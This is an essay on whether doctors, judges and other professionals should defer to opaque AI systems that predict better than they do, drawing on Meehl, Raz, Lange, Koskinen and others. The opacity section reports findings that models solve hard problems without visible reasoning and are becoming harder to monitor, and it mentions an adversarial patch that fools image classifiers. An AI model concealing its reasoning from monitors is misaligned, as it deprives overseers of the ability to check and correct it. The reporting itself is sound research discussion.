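# Deferring to opaque AI systems that predict better than people: duty, pressure and responsibility

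## Prediction, opacity and deference: the background

Deferring to an AI system means adopting its answer because the system gave it, rather than because one has checked the reasons for it. This becomes a problem when the system is opaque, meaning that the people who rely on it cannot follow or usefully describe how it gets from its input to its output. Some opaque systems now predict diagnoses, reoffending and other outcomes more accurately than the relevant professionals, though how often this happens is disputed. Philosophers, psychologists and lawyers disagree about whether a better record obliges a professional to follow such a system, and about who should be held responsible for the harm when someone follows a wrong prediction or rejects a right one.

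A radiologist reads a brain scan carefully and sees nothing wrong. A computer system with a better record than hers at finding brain bleeds flags one on the scan but gives no reason she can check. She looks again, still sees nothing, and has to sign a report.

She faces two questions that are easy to confuse: how likely the patient is to have a bleed, and what to do about it. The answer to the first is a prediction, which researchers in this field define broadly as an estimate of something not yet known, whether it concerns the future or the present. The answer to the second is a decision, such as signing the scan off as clear, ordering another one or phoning a surgeon. The system's flag bears directly on the likelihood of a bleed and only indirectly on what to do. A modest chance of a bleed might be more than enough to justify another scan but far too low to justify opening the skull, because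 a mistake in surgery does much more harm. Two doctors could therefore accept the system's estimate completely and still disagree about the next step.

Decisions still depend on predictions. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, the psychologists Grove and Meehl (1996) replied to a complaint they often heard from clinicians, that their job is to change what happens to people and not merely to forecast it. They argued that anyone who picks a treatment expects it to make a good outcome more likely, and that this expectation is already a prediction, however informal. Choosing to do nothing also rests on a prediction. If the radiologist signs off the scan as clear, she is acting on an estimate that a bleed is unlikely, even if she doesn't think of it that way.

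### Following a system and consulting it

Grove and Meehl thought it evasive to suggest that a person use both her own judgment and the system's, because the two can conflict. In their example, an equation predicts that Jones, an applicant to dental school, will do well, but the dean's committee, looking at the same facts, predicts that Jones will do poorly. The school cannot both admit and reject Jones, so somebody has to choose which prediction to act on. Grove and Meehl write that in most settings the two methods disagree in a sizable share of cases.

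This is right about actions and less clearly right about beliefs. The radiologist can treat the flag as evidence and reach an estimate between the system's and her own. But she still signs one report. If the flag always worries her a little but never changes what she writes, she is in practice going by her own judgment. Consulting a system means counting its output alongside other evidence, while following it means letting its output settle the matter when the two conflict. A human decision that departs from the system's recommendation is an override. Grove and Meehl did allow that people and formulas can improve one another over time, since a clinician's rating can be added to an equation and a clinician's hunch can suggest what the next version should include, but this doesn't help the radiologist decide what to report about the current scan.

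A person can also follow a system without deferring to it. The philosopher Marinus Ferreira, in *Inscrutable processes*, gives the example of two children who avoid being burnt by a hot stove. One keeps away because she understands that the stove will burn her, the other because his parents told him to. Ferreira calls the first child's behaviour "knowing conformity" and the second's "mere conformity". If the radiologist had seen a thin line of blood on her second look, she would have conformed knowingly, and the system would have prompted her to look harder. If she reports a probable bleed while still seeing nothing, she merely conforms, and that is deference. People defer to one another in this way too. Ferreira cites the legal scholar Yoav Dotan on courts that accept another court's result and avoid engaging with its reasoning, sometimes because they doubt their own expertise in the matter.

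### Meehl and the readable formulas

Formulas were predicting better than experts long before machine learning. In 1928 the Illinois parole board published a study of 3,000 parolees by the sociologist Ernest Burgess. He took 21 facts about each person, such as age, the nature of the crime and the number of previous offences, and counted how many pointed towards success or failure on parole. Three prison psychiatrists made their own forecasts. As Grove and Meehl retell it, the psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed and much worse at predicting who would fail. They also left many cases undecided, while the count produced a forecast for everyone.

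In a 1943 study by Sarbin, the humans had a bigger advantage in information. An equation predicted new students' grades from two numbers, an aptitude test score and the high school record. College counsellors predicted the grades after an interview, and they also had personality and interest scores, further aptitude tests and an eight-page questionnaire. The equation predicted about as well as the counsellors for women and better for men.

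Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, brought such studies together in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. In clinical prediction, an expert thinks the evidence over, perhaps with colleagues, and reaches a conclusion. In statistical prediction, an equation, a table or a simple count combines the evidence. The two methods differ in how they combine evidence, whatever kind of evidence it is. For a 1941 study of electroshock therapy, for example, Wittman built a scale from 30 items, many of them impressionistic judgments of the sort psychiatrists made every day, such as whether the patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character. Among patients who went into remission, the scale had predicted the result correctly for 90%, and the psychiatric staff for 52%. The psychiatrists apparently observed their patients well enough but were poor at combining their observations.

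Meehl reviewed about 20 comparisons of clinical and statistical prediction. He scored one for the clinicians, but a later correction made it a tie. In the rest, the statistical method did as well or better. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), an appraisal of his work, credits him with making the question central to applied psychology and with showing, against many objections, that the conflict between the methods was real.

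Forty years later, there was much more evidence, and it supported the same conclusion. Grove and Meehl report on 136 studies containing 617 separate comparisons, on subjects from medical diagnosis to parole violation to the bankruptcy of firms. They counted a study as a win only if the gap in accuracy was substantial, roughly the difference between being right 50% and 60% of the time. Formulas won 64 studies, clinicians won 8, and the other 64 showed no substantial difference. The full write-up, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), puts the formulas' average advantage at about 10%, with a substantial win in 33% to 47% of studies depending on the analysis. In most of the studies the clinicians had all the formula's information and more, and the formula never had more than they did. The clinicians' eight wins did not cluster in any field or profession,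 though Grove and Meehl had hoped to find areas where human judgment excels. They attribute those wins to chance and to the clinicians' extra information. Experience and training made little difference to how clinicians fared against the formulas.

Almost half the studies were ties, though. Grove and Meehl thought it fair to credit ties to the formula because formulas are usually cheaper. That is a good reason for whoever is paying to choose the formula, but a much weaker reason for a clinician to defer to it when she disagrees with it about a patient. If two methods have equally good records, she can't use those records to decide between them.

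Recht (2025) argues that Meehl's result holds when there are only a few possible outcomes, a machine can read the data, and people judge the predictions and decisions only on average. Under these conditions, Recht writes, statistical rules do better "almost by definition". The radiologist's situation fits them fairly well, because a bleed is either present or absent, the scan is a digital file, and the system's record covers many scans.

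The radiologist's patient, however, has only one scan. Grove and Meehl constantly met a version of this objection, that statistics describe groups while the clinician treats a unique person. They reply with a story about a prisoner whom a mad dictator forces to play Russian roulette. One revolver has five live rounds and one empty chamber, and the other has one live round and five empty chambers. The prisoner will pull the trigger only once, so there is no group to average over, yet the choice of revolver clearly matters. The argument seems hard to resist as long as the prisoner knows nothing more about the guns. But a radiologist may well know something more about her patient, and to use it she has to be able to tell whether the prediction already reflects it.

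People could check which facts the old formulas used. Burgess's tally was a list of 21 facts, and Sarbin's equation had two inputs. *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (Dawes, 1979) presents evidence that even formulas giving every factor the same weight predict numerical outcomes better than clinical intuition does, so in many cases a person could do the calculation on paper. Weighted formulas do better still, according to Grove and Meehl. A parole board member who distrusted the tally could read the list, notice that it left out the job waiting for this prisoner, and so have a definite reason to depart from it. The radiologist has no such list to check, and the system's flag would look the same whether it responded to a faint patch that she missed or to a blur that she saw and rightly ignored.

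### Why a system can be opaque

Sometimes a system is opaque because its vendor keeps information about it secret. Ferreira groups this kind of opacity with proprietary information, state secrets and backroom dealings, and regards it as the result of a political choice. Whoever made that choice could reverse it, or a regulator could force them to.

A second cause of opacity is the user's lack of training. Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, points out that most expert reasoning is a black box to most people. A patient, for example, would need something like a radiologist's medical education to follow her report fully. Ross holds that laypeople nevertheless act reasonably and ethically when they defer to experts, and proposes that relationship as a blueprint for using opaque AI. Publishing more documents does little for users who can't understand them, but education would help, as would a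 trained person who can read the documents for them.

The model's scale is also a source of opacity, and the one that better disclosure cannot remove. A deep-learning system may combine thousands or billions of finely adjusted factors, and Ferreira argues that people cannot track so many and weigh them against each other. Its engineers are not much better placed, because they wrote the training procedure rather than the model it produced. Ross notes that with very complex models there may be nobody who understands what each piece of data contributes to a given prediction. Even if a vendor published every number in the system, the radiologist would understand its predictions no better. Researchers have developed methods for generating explanations after the fact, but whether these give her what she needs is a separate question. Users also can't count on a general-purpose model to write out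 its working. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that models are getting harder to oversee. In one of the institute's tests, described by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that take strong competition students about 40 minutes, without writing down any steps. The hardest problems that earlier models solved this way take such students about 6 minutes.

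Disclosure is still valuable. People chose the system's training data, the target it optimizes and its role in the hospital, and Ferreira insists that they can be held accountable for those choices. If the radiologist learned that the developers had used only scans of adults, she would have good reason to be cautious about relying on the system for a child.

Scale also somewhat weakens the comparison with human experts. When a patient defers to a radiologist, another radiologist could question her, and she could answer. A radiologist who defers to the system is in the patient's position, but the system has no colleague she could turn to. Ferreira accepts this difference, calling such algorithms the limiting case in which asking for reasons is not feasible at all, but denies that it makes their guidance inappropriate. On this view, we should judge such a process by whether it achieves what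 we use it for, because no other measure is available. The case for deference then depends heavily on the system's record and on what a good record can establish.

### Three senses of "norm"

People sometimes claim that an accurate system imposes a norm on the professionals who work with it. They could mean that it gives those professionals a good reason to follow it. If a system finds bleeds better than a radiologist, its flag gives her a reason to think a bleed is likely, even if nobody else ever learns of the flag.

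They could also mean that the system changes what others will blame her for. If she sends the patient home and he collapses, her colleagues may well ask why she ignored the flag on file, whereas without it they might have called the collapse bad luck. This pressure comes from other people's beliefs about the system, which may rest on poor evidence.

Or the claim may be about law, for example that a court would treat ignoring the flag as negligence, or that a statute requires her to review it and record her own finding. Legal duties depend on statutes and precedents, which differ between countries and can lag well behind the technology.

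Whether a radiologist has good reason to follow an AI system is a separate question from whether she will be blamed for following or overriding it. If her hospital buys a mediocre system that its managers admire, she risks blame for overriding it even though she has no good reason to follow it. If the system is excellent but very new, she has good reason to follow it, but colleagues who have hardly heard of it would think no worse of her for ignoring it, and a court that compared her with them would find no fault. She might also follow an excellent system when it is mistaken and report a bleed that she could not see. The patient then goes through a procedure he didn't need, and people may blame her even though she had good reason to follow the system.

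## The view that a better record creates a duty to defer

Philosophers who think that people who know about a better predictor can have a duty to defer to it have mostly borrowed from a theory of political authority. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz wanted to know how a person could have good reason to subject her will to someone else's, a problem he takes up again in *The Problem of Authority*. His answer, the "service conception", is that authorities earn obedience by serving the people who obey. The main condition, the "normal justification thesis", is formulated in *The Service Conception* as requiring that a person conform better to the reasons that already apply to her if she intends to be guided by the authority than if she does not. Raz also requires that getting the matter right be more important than deciding for oneself. A matchmaker might choose a better husband for a woman than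 she would choose herself, and still have no authority over whom she marries.

An authority that meets these conditions gives what Raz calls a preemptive reason. Its ruling replaces the person's own judgment on the question, rather than being weighed alongside it. If two neighbours take a quarrel about a fence to an arbitrator, and each then weighs the ruling against their own opinion of where the fence belongs, the quarrel isn't settled.

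Raz was writing about commands, and the philosopher Linda Zagzebski extended preemption to belief. *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) describes her theory as one in which a person replaces her existing evidence with the authority's testimony. The main support for this is the track-record argument, which Lange (2025) sets out in *Epistemic Deference to AI* before criticising its conclusion. If a source reliably outperforms you, you will be right most often by adopting its answers. Anything less, such as balancing its answer against your own evidence, risks making you less accurate. Lange calls this view "AI Preemptionism" when it is applied to machines, and thinks it looks even more attractive there than among people, because some narrow systems don't get tired and have no career to protect. *Facing Epistemic Authorities* is more combative about human experts, and blames part of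 the current distrust of them on the ideal of thinking critically about everything for oneself.

In *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, Bjerring and Busch argue that once AI systems surpass doctors in accuracy, reliability and knowledge, doctors will have a prima facie obligation, both epistemic and professional, to align their verdicts with the systems'. "Prima facie" means that the obligation holds unless something outweighs it. They argue by analogy with a general practitioner who is unsure how to read an MRI scan. The general practitioner should adopt the opinion of an expert in reading scans, because the expert knows more, makes fewer diagnostic mistakes and predicts better. If a system outperforms the expert in all these ways, the expert should likewise defer to the system.

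Bjerring and Busch mostly assume that AI systems predict better than doctors, but they do cite two examples. A system for retinal disease had an error rate of 5.5%, while the two best specialists in the same study had 6.7% and 6.8%. A classifier got 12 of 15 brain studies right, while two neuroradiologists got 7 and 8. Fifteen cases are very few, and the retinal gap shrank considerably when the specialists could also use patient histories and clinical notes. Bjerring and Busch report a reviewer's suggestion that a junior doctor with little information about the patient might have a stronger duty to defer than an experienced one with a lot. That seems right, given how much the extra information helped the retinal specialists, and it means the duty would depend on who is deferring as well as on the system.

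They also mention things that might outweigh the duty. A doctor may have practical know-how that nobody can encode in a system, or a patient may have a right to refuse AI-assisted diagnosis. They criticise the result themselves, because a doctor who follows a black box can't give her patient the shared understanding that patient-centred medicine requires. They leave that conflict unresolved.

### The arithmetic of following and overriding

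Suppose that a system answers 90% of yes-or-no cases correctly and a doctor 80%, and that their errors are independent, so the doctor is no more likely to be wrong on the cases the system gets wrong than on any others. In 100 such cases, both are right in 72, only the system is right in 18, only the doctor is right in 8, and both are wrong in 2. They therefore disagree in 26 cases, and the system is right in 18 of them.

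If the doctor always follows the system, she scores 90. If she always overrides it when they disagree, she scores 80, so ten more patients in every hundred get a wrong answer. This difference gives the duty its moral weight, because a doctor owes her patients the best judgment she can reach, and here she can reach a better one just by adopting the system's. If she tosses a coin over each disagreement, which is one version of Lange's half-measure, she scores about 85. If she could somehow override the system in only the 8 cases where she alone is right, she would score 98.

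Overriding the system only when she is right would gain eight points, while overriding it every time would lose ten. Each correct override adds a point and each mistaken one subtracts a point. If the two kinds of error are equally bad, an override helps only when it is more likely to be right than wrong. In an average disagreement, her chance of being right is 8 in 26, or 31%.

To score above 90, she needs a fairly reliable sign that distinguishes the disagreements where she is right from those where she is wrong. Suppose she feels certain in 6 of the 8 disagreements where she is right and in 6 of the 18 where she is wrong. Although she is more than twice as likely to feel certain when she is right, overriding whenever she feels certain would produce six good overrides and six bad ones, and she would still score 90. If she felt certain in only 3 of the 18, she would make six good overrides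 and three bad ones, and score 93. Whether professionals choose their overrides this well is an empirical question.

The assumption that errors are independent is also unrealistic. A blurred scan is hard for both the doctor and the system, and a system trained on doctors' labels may have learned some of their mistakes. In the table, the two records stay at 90 and 80, and only the number of cases that both get wrong changes.

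| Both wrong (of 100 cases) | Disagreements | System right | Doctor right | Score with perfectly chosen overrides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 (independent errors) | 26 | 18 | 8 | 98 |
| 6 | 18 | 14 | 4 | 94 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 90 |

The more the doctor's errors overlap with the system's, the less she can achieve by overriding it. With 6 shared errors, she is right in only 22% of disagreements, and with 10 she is never right, because she is also wrong in every case the system gets wrong. Their agreement also becomes less reliable, falling from 97% correct when their errors are independent to 93% with 6 shared errors.

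In every row, the system is right in most of the cases where it and the doctor disagree. Cases that both get right, or both get wrong, add equally to the two records, so the whole ten-point lead must come from the disagreements. On yes-or-no questions, the system has the better record exactly when it is right in more of the disagreements than the doctor is. I therefore find no purely statistical reason for a doctor who knows only the two overall records to reject the track-record argument.

 

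But she will often know more than that. Imagine that 10 of the 100 patients are children, and that the system is right about 6 of them and the doctor about 8. Among the 90 adults, the system is right about 84 and the doctor about 72. The overall records are still 90 and 80, but a doctor who follows the system for adults and her own judgment for children is right about 92. This is consistent with the track-record argument, which supports following whichever source has the better record on cases like the present one. An overall average may be a poor guide to that.

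### Lange's objections to preemption

Lange thinks some AI systems could be epistemic authorities, meaning sources substantially better placed than the user to reach the truth about some subject, but he denies that their answers should preempt the user's own reasons. Critics had already raised three objections to preemption by human authorities, and he argues that each is stronger when the authority is an opaque system.

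One concern is uncritical deference. Authorities are fallible and can miss something a non-expert knows. Lange argues that an opaque system's impressive record may lead users to think it is infallible and to assume it has taken their reasons into account. A radiologist who knows about her patient's recent operation might assume that the system's flag takes the operation into account, even though the system has processed only the scan.

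A preemptionist can fairly reply that treating a system with a 90% record as infallible misreads the record, and that preemption doesn't require this mistake. Someone who is wrong two times in ten still does better by following a system she knows is wrong one time in ten. The objection works better as a prediction that people who get into the habit of not weighing their own reasons will also stop noticing when the system faces cases it handles poorly. That prediction is plausible, but it needs psychological evidence.

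Lange's worry about entrenchment comes from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, who argues that people in an irrational or corrupt community who let its authorities think for them lose the means of finding out that those authorities are wrong. Lange argues that automated systems can make this harder to detect, because they shape what their users see and don't show the hesitation or self-doubt that can reveal a failing human expert. This argument applies better to a news feed or a chatbot than to a bleed detector, because a later scan or an operation can confirm or refute the detector's flags. But a hospital could create a similar problem if its radiologists reported whatever the system flagged and developers trained the next system on those reports, because the training data would then include the old system's errors as confirmed findings.

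The remaining objection is that preemption leaves people without their own grounds for belief. A doctor who adopts an unexplained output sets aside her medical reasoning and gets no other reasoning to replace it. Lange calls this "epistemic dependence without epistemic understanding". Human experts can be opaque too, but their listeners share enough of their framework to partly reconstruct how they reached an answer.

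Preemption may be milder than this suggests. *The Service Conception* quotes Raz's clarification that preemptive reasons do not stop a person from relying on other reasons for doing what the authority directs. If the same holds for belief, the radiologist could keep any grounds that support the flag, such as a thin line of blood she finds on a second look. She would have to set aside only the grounds against it, which are the ones she would need to catch the system's mistakes.

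### The total evidence view

Lange's alternative is a total evidence view, on which the user treats the system's answer as a strong reason and combines it with her own reasons instead of substituting it for them. Even in the simple 90/80 example, the total evidence view and preemption lead to different levels of confidence. A strict preemptionist would be 90% confident in the system's answer regardless of her own conclusion. A doctor who uses all her evidence, and whose errors are independent of the system's, would be 97% confident in the system's answer when they agree and only 69% confident when they disagree. If she had to pick yes or no, she would still pick the system's answer every time, as the preemptionist does, but she could use the difference in confidence to decide which patients to send for another scan.

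Lange then turns the view into a procedure. The user withholds or revisits her deference in four circumstances:

- The question lies outside the domain in which the system has a validated record.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors in the system.
- A comparably reliable authority, human or artificial, disagrees with it.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

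Otherwise, she defers. Lange sees several advantages in this procedure. It requires professionals to stay engaged enough to notice when a condition applies, which should slow the loss of their skills. It adds accuracy to accountability and autonomy as reasons for human oversight. It also explains why distrusting a system can be rational when its record is poor or its training data is unknown.

The procedure differs somewhat from the weighing described in the definition, because in effect it offers only full deference or independent judgment. The condition about conflicting authorities shows how the results can differ. Suppose the system is right 90% of the time, the radiologist and a colleague are each right 80% of the time, and all three err independently. In 1,000 cases, the two radiologists will jointly contradict the system in 100, and they will be right in 64 of those. Weighing the evidence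 therefore favours the radiologists when they both disagree with the system. Yet neither of them is comparably reliable to the system, so on a literal reading the condition doesn't apply and the first radiologist should defer.

Lange could answer that two agreeing radiologists count as a single authority, and under these assumptions such a pair is right 94% of the time. That seems reasonable, but it makes the user weigh the opinions after all. Real radiologists also share much of their training and tend to misread the same scans, so a second opinion helps less than these figures suggest.

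Lange accepts that few current systems will easily qualify for deference. They would need sustained accuracy in their domain, continuing checks on their reliability, and some way for users to detect that one of the four conditions applies. He thinks narrow medical imaging systems come close after rigorous clinical validation.

### Whether a doctor can know what the system missed

In a case like the radiologist's, whether she must defer depends mostly on the condition about independent reasons. She has a validated system, no evidence of bias and no second opinion, only her own reading of the scan. To withhold deference, she needs to find it plausible that the system did not take into account something she knows, which is hard to judge because the system is opaque.

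It is sometimes easy to tell what information a system lacks. Suppose a nurse phones to say that the patient had an injection of contrast dye an hour ago, and that the dye can look like blood on a scan. If the system's only input is the image, the radiologist knows that it didn't receive this information. She needs only a list of the system's inputs to know this, not an understanding of its inner workings. Lange suggests that the user could also give the system the missing information and ask for an updated answer. That would work with a model that accepts text, but not with a system that accepts only images.

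Even so, knowing something the system doesn't know isn't enough. The clinicians in Grove and Meehl's studies usually had extra information too, and they still rarely predicted better. If the doctor had patient histories when she earned her 80% record, that figure already includes their usual benefit. The new fact has to be unusually informative, enough to raise her chance of being right from 31% to above 50%. The dye probably meets that standard, but a vague impression that the patient looks well probably doesn't.

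Cases are harder when her evidence is in the scan itself. She sees a blur and attributes it to the patient moving. The system processed the same blur, and she can't tell whether it discounted the blur as she did, mistook it for blood, or detected a real bleed inside it that no person would see. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, lists several technical tests that offer some help, including masking the features that seem to matter and seeing how the model's performance changes. If the flag disappeared when someone masked the blur, the radiologist would learn that the flag depended on it. She still wouldn't know whether that dependence was a mistake, and she is unlikely to have the tools or the time to run such a test during a shift.

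Much then depends on how strictly she reads "plausibly". She can nearly always suppose that an opaque system overlooked something. If the mere possibility is enough, she may withhold deference in almost any disagreement, and her score moves back towards 80. If she needs positive evidence of an oversight, she will hardly ever have it in cases like the blur, and she will defer just as a preemptionist would.

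So when all her evidence is in the scan, and nothing suggests that she is likely to be right in this disagreement, the total evidence view gives the same yes-or-no answer as preemption, but not the same level of confidence. She reports a probable bleed but is only 69% sure of it, which can justify a further test that would be pointless at 97%. Deference on moral questions is a different problem, since there may be no agreed record of right answers to compare.

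The collapse also suggests that the philosophical dispute matters less than its participants think. *Making sense of epistemic authority* considers what duties people might have towards sources that know better if preemption is false. In the radiologist's case, a duty to give the flag its full evidential weight would lead her to the same report as preemption in most disagreements. The views really differ over the nurse's phone call. A preemptionist who excluded the call as evidence would be making a serious mistake, and a sensible preemptionist would say that the system was never an authority on scans of patients with dye in them.

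### Whether a system can be an authority at all

This arithmetic doesn't require the system to be an authority. It would apply equally to a very good thermometer, and people don't usually think they have a duty to obey thermometers. Some philosophers therefore argue that talk of obligation is mistaken from the start, because software isn't the kind of thing that can have authority.

Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2024), in *Experts or Authorities*, reply to the idea that high accuracy creates an epistemic obligation to rely on a system. They argue that expertise requires a relation to understanding that AI systems lack and intellectual abilities that they do not show. They allow AI at most a weak kind of authority in certain contexts, according to *New Publication*, the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine's notice announcing the article. But they think that when a person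 successfully makes a system her own, the two form a hybrid agent that can be both an expert and an authority. Any obligations that come from superior knowledge would then concern the hybrid and not the software.

This is an attractive description of a radiologist who knows her system well, but it doesn't settle what she should do when she and the system disagree, because the hybrid still has to issue one report. In the 90/80 example, if she keeps the answers they share, the hybrid could score anywhere from 72, if she picks the wrong side in all 26 disagreements, to 98, if she picks the right side every time. A hybrid that scores 85 is worse than the software alone, and it would be odd if patients or colleagues had to defer to it merely because one of its parts understands medicine.

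On the standard view, an epistemic authority knows or understands more than the novice. Language models, on many accounts, have no beliefs and so know nothing, yet people's relationships with them resemble those between novices and experts. *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (Mizrahi, 2025) lists the responses that the philosopher Rico Hauswald considers: deny that the models are authorities, grant them something like beliefs, or change the definition of authority. Hauswald chooses the last. On his account, a person defers to a source by treating facts about it, such as its outputs, as signs of the truth that are strong enough to justify adopting the belief they indicate.

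Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, objects that Hauswald's account of authority is far too broad. Tree rings are a very reliable sign of a tree's age, so Hauswald would have to call them an authority on it, and authority would amount to nothing more than reliability. Bell would rather keep the ordinary concepts and reason about AI systems as if they were human witnesses, wherever the differences between them don't affect the question.

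The tree-ring example is a good objection to the definition but a weak one to deference. A forester who counted 80 rings but recorded the tree as 50 years old, because it looked about 50 to him, would be making a plain mistake, whether or not the rings have authority over him. If the radiologist's duty is only to form the most accurate belief she can, the argument for deference requires only that the system be reliable.

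Majszak and Sartori (2026) defend a similar position in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*. They are replying to a paper Boisseau published earlier that year, which attacks the popular analogy between AI and human experts. In their view, the analogy was meant to show only that an AI system can be a source of epistemic authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They add that something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert, and that AI may be a new kind of case that is both. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* draws the distinction between expertise and authority for human experts, and holds that people can rely on an expert without believing her on her authority. The radiologist could likewise rely on the flag as evidence without deciding whether it has any authority.

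Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, starts from a distinction that many philosophers accept, that trust can be betrayed whereas reliance can only be disappointed. Scientists constantly depend on work they can't check, and Koskinen holds that this is acceptable only because they trust colleagues who can answer for it. A biologist who doesn't understand her microscope likewise trusts the people who designed it, who do understand it. But nobody fully understands how a deep-learning system reaches its results, so nobody can take full and informed responsibility for them, including for any value judgments hidden in how it sorts cases.

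To show what can go wrong, Koskinen describes a small printed patch of psychedelic colours designed by Brown and colleagues. When the patch appears in a photograph, image classifiers tend to identify the scene as a toaster, whatever else is in it. It is not entirely clear why the patch works so well. A classifier could have an excellent record on ordinary photographs and still have this weakness, and its developers might not know about it until someone looked for it.

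Koskinen also discusses the main alternative, the "computational reliabilism" of Durán and Formanek. They hold that scientists may rely on an opaque process when they can use validation, robustness tests, a history of successful use and expert knowledge to show that it consistently gives reliable results. Koskinen agrees that this describes current practice well, but she objects that it describes reliance and leaves out trust.

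Peters thinks her standard would rule out human scientists too. He imagines a neuroradiologist who supports a diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease by pointing to plaques in a region of the brain and citing her training on thousands of scans and her record of accurate readings. These are good reasons for others to accept her diagnosis, but neither she nor they can be certain that the plaques led her to it, because irrelevant features may have influenced her without her noticing. If this kind of opacity made trust impossible, nobody could trust any scientist. Peters also argues that developers can take responsibility for an opaque system, since they choose its training data and test, monitor and correct it. He doesn't think reliability alone is enough. Among other things, developers should work with scientific experts and offer explanations of the outputs that are reasonably faithful to the model.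 He treats trust as a matter of degree, so an opaque system may deserve somewhat less of it than a human team.

Peters seems right that full transparency is too much to ask of anyone. But a weaker form of Koskinen's point about accountability still holds, and other writers argue for it without relying on opacity. Mizrahi argues that if language models can't take responsibility for their outputs, they don't deserve the respect people give to epistemic authorities. Sparrow and colleagues (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that what a machine "asserts" can justify a belief or an action only if one or more people accept responsibility for it.

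Taken literally, that is hard to reconcile with the tree rings, which justify beliefs although nobody answers for them. It is much more convincing when applied to the system's record. The radiologist believes the 90% figure because other people ran the tests, chose which patients to include, decided what counted as a correct answer and told her the result. She did not watch the system read thousands of scans herself, so if those people were careless or had a product to sell, the figure could be wrong in ways she can't detect. The track-record argument therefore depends on trust in people, even when the system itself needs only to be reliable. If a hospital can't name anyone who will vouch for the figure, she has much less reason to defer.

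## The view that people are owed reasons as well as accuracy

Suppose the hospital can name people who ran sound tests on the system and vouch for its 90% record. The radiologist can describe those tests if the patient asks why he should believe the flag, but she has no answer if he asks what she has found in his brain. Some philosophers think this is a failing even when the flag is correct. In their view, giving someone a correct answer can still wrong him if nobody can justify it to him, because he is entitled to take part in decisions about his life, or at least to examine and dispute the reasons for them. This is a moral claim, separate from whether the law gives him a right to an explanation.

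### A doctor's reasons

Bjerring and Busch see a conflict between the duty to defer and patient-centred medicine, in which doctor and patient share information, deliberate together and arrive at a "shared mind" about what to do. Their argument that opaque systems prevent this goes roughly as follows:

1. A patient can decide autonomously and rationally only if she can make sense of the medical information and use it to further her own goals.
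2. She depends on her doctor for that information, so he has to make sense of it first.
3. A doctor who honours his duty to defer will recommend what the system recommends.
4. If the system is opaque, he doesn't know why it produced that recommendation and can't tell her.
5. She therefore has to decide without information that she needs.

Bjerring and Busch imagine a patient called Mary. A network with data on millions of people estimates her risk of an aggressive breast cancer at 92%. It combines hundreds of variables in ways no researcher can explain. When Mary asks why her risk is so high, her doctor can only reply that the figure comes from a complex analysis of people who resemble her, and that the network is very accurate. Bjerring and Busch doubt that most people would find this even minimally informative.

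Mary may not need more than this to decide. If the figure is sound, it may be the most useful fact she has. Their treatment example is more convincing. The network ranks removing both breasts as the treatment most likely to succeed and gives hormone treatment a low chance, but Mary would much prefer the hormones. Her doctor can describe the side effects of both, but not why the hormones would probably fail. If the low figure were due to something she could change, such as another medicine she takes, she might want to change that first.

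She also needs to know whether the ranking fits her values. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, discuss the worry that a system might rank treatments by how much they prolong life when the patient cares more about avoiding suffering. They reply that the problem is a lack of choice, not opacity. The system should offer several suitable treatments, and the doctor should explain what each would mean for the patient, which he can do without explaining the algorithm. This seems right but incomplete. A treatment is justifiable to Mary only if it suits her values and she can see that it does, so somebody must at least tell her what counts as success in the network's ranking. The developers know that, even if they can't explain how the network estimates her chances.

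Bjerring and Busch acknowledge that patients differ in how much they want to take part in decisions. They also call their examples extreme, because many medical systems will be less opaque than the one in Mary's case.

### A judge's reasons

Mary needs reasons because she has a choice to make, but a defendant doesn't choose his sentence, so any claim he has to reasons must have a different basis. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues that courts owe people decisions made on the right kind of grounds, and that an AI judge would not meet this duty even if it never made a mistake.

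Ebrahimi Afrouzi imagines a universe in which statistical patterns in existing texts determine every future text. A "syntax monster" can use those patterns to predict, word for word, what any human judge would write. People appoint it as a judge, and it rules that Tom must pay Chris ten shillings. When Tom asks why, the monster can truthfully answer only that certain characters appear in certain arrangements in earlier documents. This explains what caused the ruling but gives no reason why Tom ought to pay. The same would be true if a human judge could say only that she had missed lunch. Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks Tom could reasonably laugh and walk away.

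Ebrahimi Afrouzi allows that a judge's reasons may be bad, as long as they are the kind of consideration that could justify a ruling. He thinks correlations never are. Since data-driven AI produces its decisions from correlations, he concludes that an AI judge would have the monster's defect however advanced it became. The objection doesn't apply to market forecasts. If the monster replaced an economist, its reports would contain everything hers did, because she also relies on causes and correlations.

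Ebrahimi Afrouzi says this argument would hold even if everyone could see exactly what an AI judge based its decisions on. Better explanations therefore can't address it, although they might help Mary.

The legal scholar Eugene Volokh takes the opposite view. If AI judges learn to write persuasive opinions, he sees little reason to prefer human judges for most legal questions. He thinks an opinion should give reasons that support the result but needn't describe how the AI reached it. Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that such reasons have nothing to do with the basis of the decision. He argues that in many cases several outcomes are defensible beforehand, and the one the court picks is right partly because it came from a defensible process. He counts deciding on the basis of reasons as such a process, but not deciding by correlation and attaching reasons later.

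The argument is weakest where it infers what a system's decisions rest on from how the system computes. One objection is that human judges run on neurons, which don't process justifications either. Ebrahimi Afrouzi answers that this confuses two levels: neurons correspond to a computer's circuits, while normative reasoning emerges at a higher level. A defender of AI judges could similarly say that a system might work by correlation at one level and still, at a higher one, reverse its ruling on learning that Tom had already paid. Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that algorithms reduce to what happens in their circuits, while minds, by wide consensus, don't reduce to what happens in neurons. This reply relies heavily on a disputed area of philosophy.

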